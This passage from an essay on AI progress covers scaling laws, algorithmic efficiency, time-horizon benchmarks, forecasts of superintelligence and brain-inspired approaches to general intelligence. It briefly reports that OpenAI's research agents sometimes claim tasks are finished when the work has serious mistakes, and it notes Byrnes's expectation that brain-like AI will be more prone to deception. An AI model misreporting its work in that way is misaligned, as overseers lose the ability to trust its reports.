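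A third group thinks the question is badly posed, because finding better methods itself takes a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas work well only at large scale. Training a model to reason at length, for example, would probably have been a waste of time with one as small as GPT-2, but it works very well with larger ones. Developers often can't tell which ideas will work until they run large experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) cites media reports suggesting that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments rather than for final training runs and serving customers.

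### What ten times more computation buys

The strongest evidence for Sutton's view is how predictably language models improve with scale. During training, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss measures how badly it does: the lower the probability it gave to the correct token, the higher the loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that a simple formula, known as a scaling law, predicts the loss from the number of weights $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

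$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for too small a model, and the third is the penalty for too little data. The fitted values were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Training takes about $6ND$ operations.

Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula gives

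$$L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.937$$

Suppose the developers had ten times as much computation and divided it equally between a larger model and more data. Each would grow by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, and the loss would be

$$L = 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 \approx 1.865$$

Repeating the step twice more takes training compute to roughly the level of Grok 4:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Loss above the floor | Typical probability given to the correct token |
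|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^23 | 1.937 | 0.247 | 14.4% |
| 6 × 10^24 | 1.865 | 0.175 | 15.5% |
| 6 × 10^25 | 1.814 | 0.124 | 16.3% |
| 6 × 10^26 | 1.778 | 0.088 | 16.9% |

Each tenfold increase in computation removes about 29 percent of the remaining avoidable loss, so halving that loss takes about 100 times as much computation. The exact return depends on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured a weaker relationship with different data, in which a tenfold increase removes 19 percent and halving takes about 1,700 times as much computation.

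These improvements look tiny, and the formula doesn't predict what a model with a lower loss will be able to do. The only way to find out has been to train one. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the losses of OpenAI's models on the company's own code, before any further training. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. A model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models assigned to the correct token rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then 47 percent.

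Nobody knew beforehand that those abilities would appear at those losses. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more new abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. A forecaster can therefore predict a larger model's loss quite well and still have little idea whether the model will be generally intelligent.

OpenAI's data also show that abilities can improve while the loss barely moves. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year. During the slow period, OpenAI's models learned to reason at length, which greatly increased what they could do without lowering their loss. OpenAI credits the later acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, but doesn't separate their effects.

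### Why exponential inputs give steady gains

Suppose a model's score on some test rises by $b$ points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and that training compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year. After $t$ years, the score is

$$S(t) = S(0) + b \, t \log_{10} g$$

which is a straight line. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, $\log_{10} 5$ is 0.7, so the score rises by $0.7b$ points annually. A developer who instead added a fixed amount of computing power each year, equal to the starting amount, would get a tenfold increase in nine years and then wait 90 years for the next one. Anything that slows the exponential growth in computing power therefore slows progress too, unless methods make up the difference.

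The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen in a roughly straight line, but the line has become steeper. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. If training compute grows about fivefold a year, or 0.7 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase corresponds to 20 points with reasoning models and about 9 without them.

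Growth in training compute did not speed up, so it can't explain the difference. The main change was a new training method, in which developers used reinforcement learning to reward models for reaching correct answers after long reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Marcus could fairly count this as evidence for the importance of new ideas, though Sutton could point out that the idea was a new way to use computation, since reasoning models do far more of it for each answer.

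Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the turning point in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. Other improvements may therefore have contributed to the speedup, though estimated turning points are imprecise. The speedup may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that programming and mathematics dominate the available long-running tests, and that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer.

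A straight line on this index is also compatible with exponential growth in what models can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam reports that among models METR has tested, a gain of about five points on the index corresponds to a doubling in the length of tasks they complete 80 percent of the time. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year makes the tasks about seven times longer each year.

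### How much comes from better methods?

By most estimates, better methods and data cut the computation needed for a given result severalfold a year, but these estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects studies with central estimates from 3-fold to 16-fold, and one study has a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 64. The article's own guess is 10-fold, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50.

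Combining these figures with the growth in training compute shows how little of the progress comes from better hardware. Training compute grows fivefold a year because spending grows 3.5-fold and a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much. If methods also improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, and each source's share on a logarithmic scale is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\ln(\text{its growth factor})}{\ln(\text{growth factor of effective compute})}$$

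| Source of growth | Share if methods improve 3-fold a year | Share if they improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| More computing per dollar | 13% | 9% |
| More spending on computing | 46% | 32% |
| Better methods and data | 41% | 59% |

The falling price of computation, which Moravec and Kurzweil relied on, accounts for only about a tenth of recent growth. Most of the rest comes from investors' money and researchers' work, though nobody knows the proportions well.

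But the table treats computing power and methods as independent, and they probably aren't. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that methods became about 20,000 times more efficient in roughly a decade. Gundlach and colleagues later tried to find the source of that gain. They removed modern features from a small language model one by one and measured how much more computation it needed. For most features, the computation needed less than doubled. A full set of modern methods was only about eight times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, which reads text one token at a time.

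They then trained LSTMs and transformers, the type that replaced them, at a range of sizes. To reach a fairly high loss, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer. To reach a lower one, it needed 29 times as much. The gap widens because the two have different exponents. If the avoidable loss falls as $C^{-a}$ for the old method and $C^{-b}$ for the new one, where $C$ is the new method's training compute, the new method's advantage grows as

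$$C^{\,b/a \,-\, 1}$$

With $b$ 30 percent larger than $a$, for example, the advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computation.

Extrapolating to the typical training budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The switch from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and data together account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a training budget of 10^16 FLOP, the gain is only about 20-fold. Much of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of inventions may therefore come from using a couple of them at ever larger scale.

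The evidence for this is suggestive but comes from small experiments. The largest models had 29 million weights, so the 2023 estimate extrapolates over several orders of magnitude. The two changes still account for most of the gain even if the difference between the exponents is 25 percent larger or smaller than measured.

Better data may be just as important. Developers now filter their training text heavily and use existing models to write more of it. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with about 3 percent of the training compute. Epoch AI's article suggests that data could account for most of the measured efficiency gain. If so, the usual term "algorithmic progress" is misleading. Some of the gain still depends on computing power, because developers have to train and run the larger model, and estimates usually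 leave that computation out.

### Getting the same answer for less

The cost of running a model has fallen even faster than the cost of computing power. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

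Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that prices fell more slowly, by 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They tried to isolate the contribution of better methods by looking only at models that anyone can download and run, where competition keeps profit margins low, and dividing out the falling price of hardware. This left a decline of about threefold a year. Prices fell fastest for high scores, by 31-fold a year in the top group on one test and only 1.7-fold in the bottom group, which may be why the 75 percent score became cheap so quickly.

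These savings haven't made the best AI cheap to run. Developers have used them to get better answers from newer, larger models that reason for longer, so the cost of running a whole benchmark stayed flat or rose over the same period.

Efficiency gains also let existing chips do more work. Over a year, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the average unit of computing power supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. This matters for general intelligence because a company with enough capacity can run many copies of a model and run each copy for longer on a problem.

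### Old methods on today's hardware

If hardware were the main thing holding AI back, a developer with modern chips and old methods should get something close to modern results. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates allow a rough test. An LSTM trained with the typical budget of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, would do only as well as a modern transformer trained with

$$\frac{1.3 \times 10^{22}}{3{,}360} \approx 4 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP}$$

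An H100 at peak speed could train that transformer in a little over an hour. The same chip would need about 150 days to train the LSTM, and probably much longer in practice, because an LSTM has to process text in order, which leaves many of the GPU's parallel circuits idle.

New methods, even those that have mattered most, also achieve little without much computing power. At 10^16 FLOP, a 20-fold efficiency gain makes a modern model only as good as an old one trained with 2 × 10^17 FLOP, about a three-millionth of what Chinchilla used.

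Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI released five years later. The two used about the same amount of training compute, but the newer one does far better on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions. The comparison implies that efficiency improved 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

Hardware and methods therefore multiply each other's effects, which fits the third group's position best. Sutton was right about which methods win, but the comparison between LSTMs and transformers shows how much can depend on having the right one. No company could have afforded hardware fast enough to make an LSTM match a modern language model.

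The recent speedup at Anthropic is harder to interpret. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded that benchmark scores for the company's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR thinks Anthropic's use of AI in its own research probably explains most of the speedup.

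Computing power still mattered, because AI assistants need a lot of it. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion.

### What current systems can do

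METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, on tasks that mostly involve software. The best public models reach up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour for the best model in March 2025.

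The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* argued in early 2026 that this growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets and its computing use could no longer grow faster than the total. No slowdown had appeared by November.

The mathematics results of autumn 2026 go beyond what any software benchmark could have shown. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude then helped cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

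OpenAI tried a broader approach, giving an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). In October the company posted solutions or partial progress on 372 of them, roughly one in eleven, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. A mathematician who made progress on one famous open problem in eleven would be the most successful in history, but the model made no progress on most of the problems it tried.

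Pachocki links OpenAI's results to general pretraining because they began when the company switched to a model with a lower loss. This is good evidence that scaling up a general method can produce abilities that nobody designed. It is weaker evidence that more computing power alone can do so, since the lower loss came from both research and computing power.

### What they still can't do

OpenAI also tracks how often its agents complete real research tasks without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The results vary greatly with the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds several categories:

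| Kind of work at OpenAI | Tasks completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

The agents still have trouble planning experiments and judging which research is worth doing. They also sometimes report that a task is finished when the work contains serious mistakes, so researchers have to supervise them closely.

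An agent that completes 46 percent of tasks lasting two to four hours has a time horizon of roughly that length, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Much of this gap may arise because METR bases its task times on people with general skills. Naam cites an estimate that an expert who already knows the code can be up to ten times faster.

The gap is too large for that explanation when agents are held to a higher standard of reliability. Naam calculates that agents complete 80 percent of real tasks only when the tasks take about 16 minutes at OpenAI or nine at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an allowance for ambiguous or impossible requests. Marcus objects even to the 50 percent standard, because few employers would accept a worker who failed half the time.

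Models do worst on tasks where nobody can check the answer automatically. In METR's latest tests, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which is hard to supply for choosing a good research direction when it may take years to show whether the choice was right.

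Current systems surpass nearly everyone at some cognitive tasks but are unreliable at others that many people find easier, so they don't yet have general intelligence.

### What forecasters make of it

In autumn 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was among those who began to expect superintelligence sooner. Earlier that year, Patel would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of progress in mathematics.

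Pachocki similarly says that AI research relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but that researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years. Pachocki thinks AI could start finding many of these ideas as soon as 2027.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel hosted, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Erdil and a colleague argued that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy, and that research and development contributed only modestly to past productivity growth. If so, there is less reason to expect AI to transform everything soon after it learns to do research.

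Part of the disagreement is about whether success in mathematics will carry over to other fields. A proof is either valid or not, and Lean can check it in hours. Testing a new training method takes an expensive experiment, and nobody can check a company's strategy or a scientific agenda that way. For Patel's forecast for every field by 2030 to come true, AI must improve quickly on these harder-to-check tasks. METR has found some improvement on them, but the failures in its latest tests show that models still need to improve a lot.

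Forecasters also disagree about what would happen once AI could do AI research itself. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies the efficiency of AI methods by $2^r$. If $r$ is greater than 1, each improvement frees enough capacity to bring the next one sooner, and progress accelerates even without more chips, whereas progress gradually slows if $r$ is less than 1. Published estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of 1.

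Epoch AI's article points to two errors in these estimates. They assume that methods improve only threefold a year, and a faster rate would raise $r$. They also attribute gains to researchers that may have come from running a few inventions at larger scale, and correcting for this would lower $r$. The article's author leans against an explosion and gives a 15 percent chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year. If better methods depend on ever larger training runs, automating the researchers wouldn't remove the need for more chips and electricity, and AI progress would still slow when spending on them levelled off.

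## Does general intelligence need a brain-like machine?

A machine could have general intelligence without resembling a brain internally, but that doesn't mean anyone can build one. Some researchers expect today's methods to be enough, while others think the brain uses design principles that AI still lacks.

### Aircraft and birds

The best-known argument against copying the brain compares AI with flight. In their standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig point out that inventors succeeded when they stopped imitating birds and began studying aerodynamics. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a more general version of the argument in the 1960s. He argued that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, so very different physical systems could have the same mental state.

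The Wright brothers copied some features of birds but ignored most others. Wilbur Wright noticed that birds twist their wingtips to keep their balance, and the brothers controlled their first aircraft by twisting its wings. Aircraft engineers also had a theory of lift that applied to both birds and machines, which helped them decide what to leave out. AI has no comparable theory of intelligence, so nobody can say in advance which features of the brain a machine would need for general intelligence and which it could do without.

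### What the brain might still teach AI

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador led the best-known proposal for learning more from the brain, *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022). It suggests an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal must handle its surroundings as skilfully as the real one. The test focuses on abilities that animals inherited from 500 million years of evolution, rather than on language or game playing.

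Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) update the case in *NeuroAI and Beyond*. They accept that larger models may keep improving, but they think scaling alone is unlikely to close three gaps. AI is bad at handling the physical world, learns in a way that makes it brittle, and needs too much energy and data. The energy gap affects cost more than ability, and brain-inspired chips have so far narrowed it mainly for small networks.

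In an earlier report with the same title, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) go further and suggest that general intelligence requires a body. They argue that all the agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. This is weak evidence, because those agents are also all made of living cells, and few people in AI think cells are necessary.

Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded the handheld-computer company Palm, looks instead to the structure of the cortex, which repeats a small circuit called a cortical column many times. In Hawkins's theory, each column learns models of whole objects by combining what it senses with where its sensor is. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) tests Monty, a program based on this theory. Monty senses one small patch of an object, moves, and updates a score for each object and orientation that might fit. If a mug and a soup can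 have similar scores, it checks the spot where the mug's handle should be.

Hawkins's team expects such modules to work "at any level of abstraction" (*The Thousand Brains Project*, 2024). The published tests so far cover 77 household objects in a simulator. Hawkins was still promoting the approach in February 2026, in *Are Large Language Models a Dead End?*, an episode of the BBC programme The Artificial Human.

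The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet. Like Kurzweil, he points to the small size of the genome. He adds that the brain's design changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet it allowed people to invent farming, science and computers. Byrnes thinks language models will never be able to found and run a large company unaided, but that a brain-like algorithm could, and that one gaming GPU might be enough even to train it. He guesses that training would take a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. For Chinchilla, a language model from that year, a thousandth of the training compute is 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which an RTX 5080 could perform in about two months at peak speed.

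The brain is good evidence that an efficient learning algorithm exists, but not that anyone will find it soon or that less efficient methods can't work. Byrnes compared the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which might be simple even though nobody had found it. Claude later proved the hypothesis with a complicated proof, so in that case, at least, a laborious method succeeded before anyone found a simple one.

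### Sceptics who aren't trying to copy the brain

Some critics of language models want a different kind of AI, but not necessarily a brain-like one. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, regards language models as a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his startup AMI. In Paris in September, he repeated that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). His alternative, JEPA, learns to predict an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of each word or pixel. This resembles some theories of how the brain learns, but JEPA is a conventional deep network, without spikes or cortical columns.

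The Riemann proof didn't change the sceptics' minds. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stressed that Alpöge had guided the model over several months and denied that general intelligence had arrived.

Even if AI does need a new approach, the delay could be short. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* bases this argument on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a situation which has lasted $a$ years will probably last about $a$ more. One way to write the chance that the next breakthrough arrives within $t$ years is

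$$P = 1 - \frac{a}{a+t}$$

Transformers appeared nine years before the essay, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is $1 - 9/12$, or 25 percent. For an advance as big as deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 percent after about five years. The rule uses no information about the problem, so it is more useful as a warning against confident long forecasts than as a forecast. The essay also argues that companies could scale up a new method quickly because they already have the hardware.

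### What AI has already borrowed

Zador and colleagues write that the major leaps in AI share an origin in neuroscience. That is true of some much more than others:

| Idea in AI | Related idea about brains or behaviour | How direct the debt was |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial neurons | A 1943 model of the neuron as a logic gate | Direct, but greatly simplified |
| Layered vision networks | Recordings from cats' visual cortex | Direct for the layout, not for the training |
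| Reward-prediction learning | Experiments on how animals learn | Direct from psychology; the brain evidence came later |
| Replay of past experience | Patterns that rats' brains repeat during sleep | Loose; AI had the method first |
| Attention in transformers | Selective attention | Loose; mainly an analogy |
| Spikes and local learning rules | How most neurons signal and synapses change | Leading AI systems use neither |

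Vision networks are the ones based most closely on the brain. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge in one place, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere in a wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a layered network with a similar arrangement. LeCun later trained such networks with backpropagation, a method that didn't come from studying the brain.

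In reward-prediction learning, a program learns from the difference between what it expected and what it got:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $V$ is the future reward the program predicts in its old situation $s$ and its new one $s'$, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Sutton and Andrew Barto developed the method from psychologists' models of animal learning. In the 1990s, this AI method helped neuroscientists explain recordings from certain neurons that release dopamine. The neurons follow much the same rule, firing more when a reward is better than expected and less when an expected reward doesn't come.

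Replay, in which a program relearns from stored experiences, has a similar history. Long-Ji Lin described such a program in 1992, two years before neuroscientists reported that during sleep, rats' brains repeat patterns from the day. DeepMind's researchers later cited the biology when they used replay in a program that played Atari games. The attention mechanism began in 2014 as a way for translation programs to pick out the relevant words of the original sentence.

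AI has borrowed some broad ideas from the study of brains and animals, but few of the brain's mechanisms. Nearly all modern AI depends on backpropagation, which is probably not how brains learn. Leadholm and colleagues think that attempts to reconcile backpropagation with learning in the brain are inconsistent with several facts of neurobiology. This history justifies studying the brain further, but it doesn't give much reason to expect that the next advance has to come from there.

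### Learning from less data

A child has heard or read at most about 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on that much text or less. LeCun says a typical large model is trained on 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person 400,000 years to read at 12 hours a day (reported in Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*). At three-quarters of a word per token, the model gets about 225,000 times as many words as the child.

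Larger models can't close this gap by size alone. In Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, an infinitely large model would have no penalty for being too small, so all of its avoidable loss would come from limited data. To match Chinchilla's loss, it would need

$$\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}} = 0.247 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad D \approx 3.2 \times 10^{11} \text{ tokens}$$

That is less than a quarter of what Chinchilla used, but still about 2,400 times as many words as a 13-year-old has met.

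Models are getting closer to children in how little text they need to learn basic language skills, mainly through conventional engineering. The first BabyLM Challenge, in 2023, limited training text to roughly the number of words a child encounters. The winning models, which used a modified transformer, beat some models trained on trillions of words on tests of grammar and language understanding. Many other teams imitated a child's development by starting with easier text, but this mostly didn't help. No model trained on so few words can yet reason as well as a 13-year-old.

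LeCun thinks that counting words misses most of what a child learns from. Kiến Thức's *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* sets out his comparison. A model's 20 trillion tokens, at three bytes each, come to 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, receiving about 2 megabytes of visual information a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^{6} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

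This is 115 terabytes, so by this measure the child has received more data than the model. But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, since what a child sees usually changes little from one moment to the next. Children born blind also learn to speak and reason. The calculation is better evidence that text leaves out a lot about the physical world than evidence that children need as much data as machines.

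### Learning without forgetting

Animals learn over many time scales, from seconds to a lifetime. Fellous and colleagues point out that language models have only two, a long period of training and a period of use in which their weights stay fixed. Simply continuing to train a network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Zador and colleagues give the example of a medical image classifier that does worse when it is used at a new hospital with different scanners and can't correct itself.

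Companies mostly work around this by having models write notes and read them later. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that such methods will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, as models get better at using their notes. Anthropic's Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

Byrnes argues that a language model's notes can't replace changes to its weights. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he imagines training a model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then giving it a linear algebra textbook to read. Each concept in the book depends on others, as eigenvectors depend on matrices. A person would work through the book for months, and their synapses would change along the way. The model would have to make sense of the whole chain of concepts again for every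 token it writes, in a fixed number of layers. Byrnes says its own notes wouldn't help, because it would understand them no better than the textbook.

Commenters replied that the model could learn to write explanations suited to itself, each making the next concept easier to learn. Reinforcement learning could reward it for doing this well. They added that automating AI research may not require learning a whole new field, since models already know the existing ones. Byrnes's experiment would be a good test of the disagreement, but nobody has run it.

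Some newer methods do change the weights. In February 2026, the company Sakana AI described a network that reads a document and immediately produces a small set of extra weights for a language model. Byrnes doesn't count this as the kind of learning he means, because he thinks it wouldn't let a model build up new fields of knowledge over many years.

Monty is a more brain-like alternative. It stores a separate three-dimensional model of each object and changes only the part it is currently learning, so learning a new object leaves the old models intact. Leadholm and colleagues report that it compares favourably with a standard image network at continual learning. But the ideas in a mathematics textbook are harder to store separately than household objects. Better notes and longer memory are narrowing the practical gap, but neither scale nor brain-inspired methods have yet produced a machine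 that can keep learning as a person does over a career.

### Physical skill

Moravec observed in 1988 that chess is easier for computers than walking or catching a ball. Zador and colleagues think this is still true. They say no existing robot can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the most capable robot in a typical home is a vacuum cleaner. They attribute this partly to robots' bodies. A human fingertip has about 240 touch sensors per square centimetre, and springy tendons store energy and steady a limb without computation. Engineers usually design a robot's body and its control system separately, while evolution shaped animals' bodies and brains together.

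Two days after the Riemann announcement, LeCun mocked talk of superintelligence. He pointed out that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while cars that can drive themselves everywhere still don't exist despite billions of hours of training data. As NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports, critics answered that the teenager has had 17 years of practice at seeing and moving, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. Driverless taxis show that data and engineering can produce a hard physical skill without copying the brain, but they are much less flexible than a person.

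Leading robotics teams are now trying to get that flexibility from scale, by taking large models trained on internet data and adapting them to robots. Leadholm and colleagues say that these systems still lack human-like skill, and Monty, which has been tested only in simulation so far, is no closer to it. This gap may matter less for step 4 of the argument than the other two, though, because a machine could match people at cognitive tasks without being able to cook.

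### Do language models already resemble brains?

Language models aren't built like brains, but they might process language in a similar way. To find out, researchers use scanners or implanted electrodes to record people's brain activity while they read or listen. They run the same sentences through a language model and take the values from one of its layers. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the brain recordings from those values, and test it on sentences they didn't use for the fitting.

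Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models this way in 2021. The best, a version of GPT-2, predicted nearly 100 percent of the explainable variation in two of three datasets. Brain recordings are noisy, so the researchers counted as explainable only the variation they estimated could be predicted from other people's brain activity. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the brain better. In 2023, Richard Antonello and colleagues found that the match improved by about 15 percent as models grew from 125 million to 30 billion weights.

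However, the high scores may have simpler causes. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed Schrimpf's datasets in 2024. Brain activity drifts slowly, so sentences read close together produce similar recordings. The original analysis divided the sentences at random, which often put one neighbour in the training set and another in the test set. With this split, a feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did. When Feghhi's team kept neighbouring sentences together, most of the remaining match between the models and brain activity in the main scanner dataset came from sentence length, sentence position and the meanings of individual words. Context and sentence structure added only a little.

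*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter standard. A model should behave like a person, and its internal activity should differ from a person's by no more than people's brains differ from each other. A language model that passed would weaken the case for copying the brain's structure, since it would have developed internal representations similar to the brain's without spikes or cortical columns.

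### Could a copied brain get there first?

Emulation might avoid the search for design principles, because an exact enough copy of a brain should work even if nobody understands why. But it is unlikely to be the first route to general intelligence. At the past rate of improvement, the cost of a human connectome will take about 50 years to fall to $10 billion, while even Erdil's relatively cautious median date for full automation is 2040. Advanced AI could speed up the tracing and modelling, but it would then have come before emulation, and people or robots would still have to slice and image a whole brain.

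An emulation would also struggle to compete on cost. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the 1,250 to 12,500 chips that could hold a brain's synapses cost $2,500 to $25,000 an hour, even if the emulation runs in real time. A highly paid professional might cost $200 an hour. The same chips could instead run between 80 and 1,500 copies of a large language model that needs 8 to 16 chips per copy. Cheaper hardware would reduce the cost of both emulations and language models. Engineers might also compress the emulation by training a smaller network to imitate it, but the smaller network might no longer think like the original person, especially over months or years.

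The remaining reason to build a brain emulation is that it would copy a particular person. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope that AI with an architecture like ours would be easier to align with human values, and a copy of someone trustworthy might start out with those values. But the copy would have to be very accurate, because drugs that make small changes to brain chemistry can alter a person's mood, memory and judgement, and errors in an emulation could do the same. Nobody knows how even a faithful copy would behave after long isolation, or if someone duplicated it thousands of times.

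A machine that copies only how the cortex learns offers no such reassurance, because it could still lack the social instincts that lead people to care about one another. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to succeed but hopes researchers will take a long time to develop it, because he thinks it will be more prone to deception than language models.
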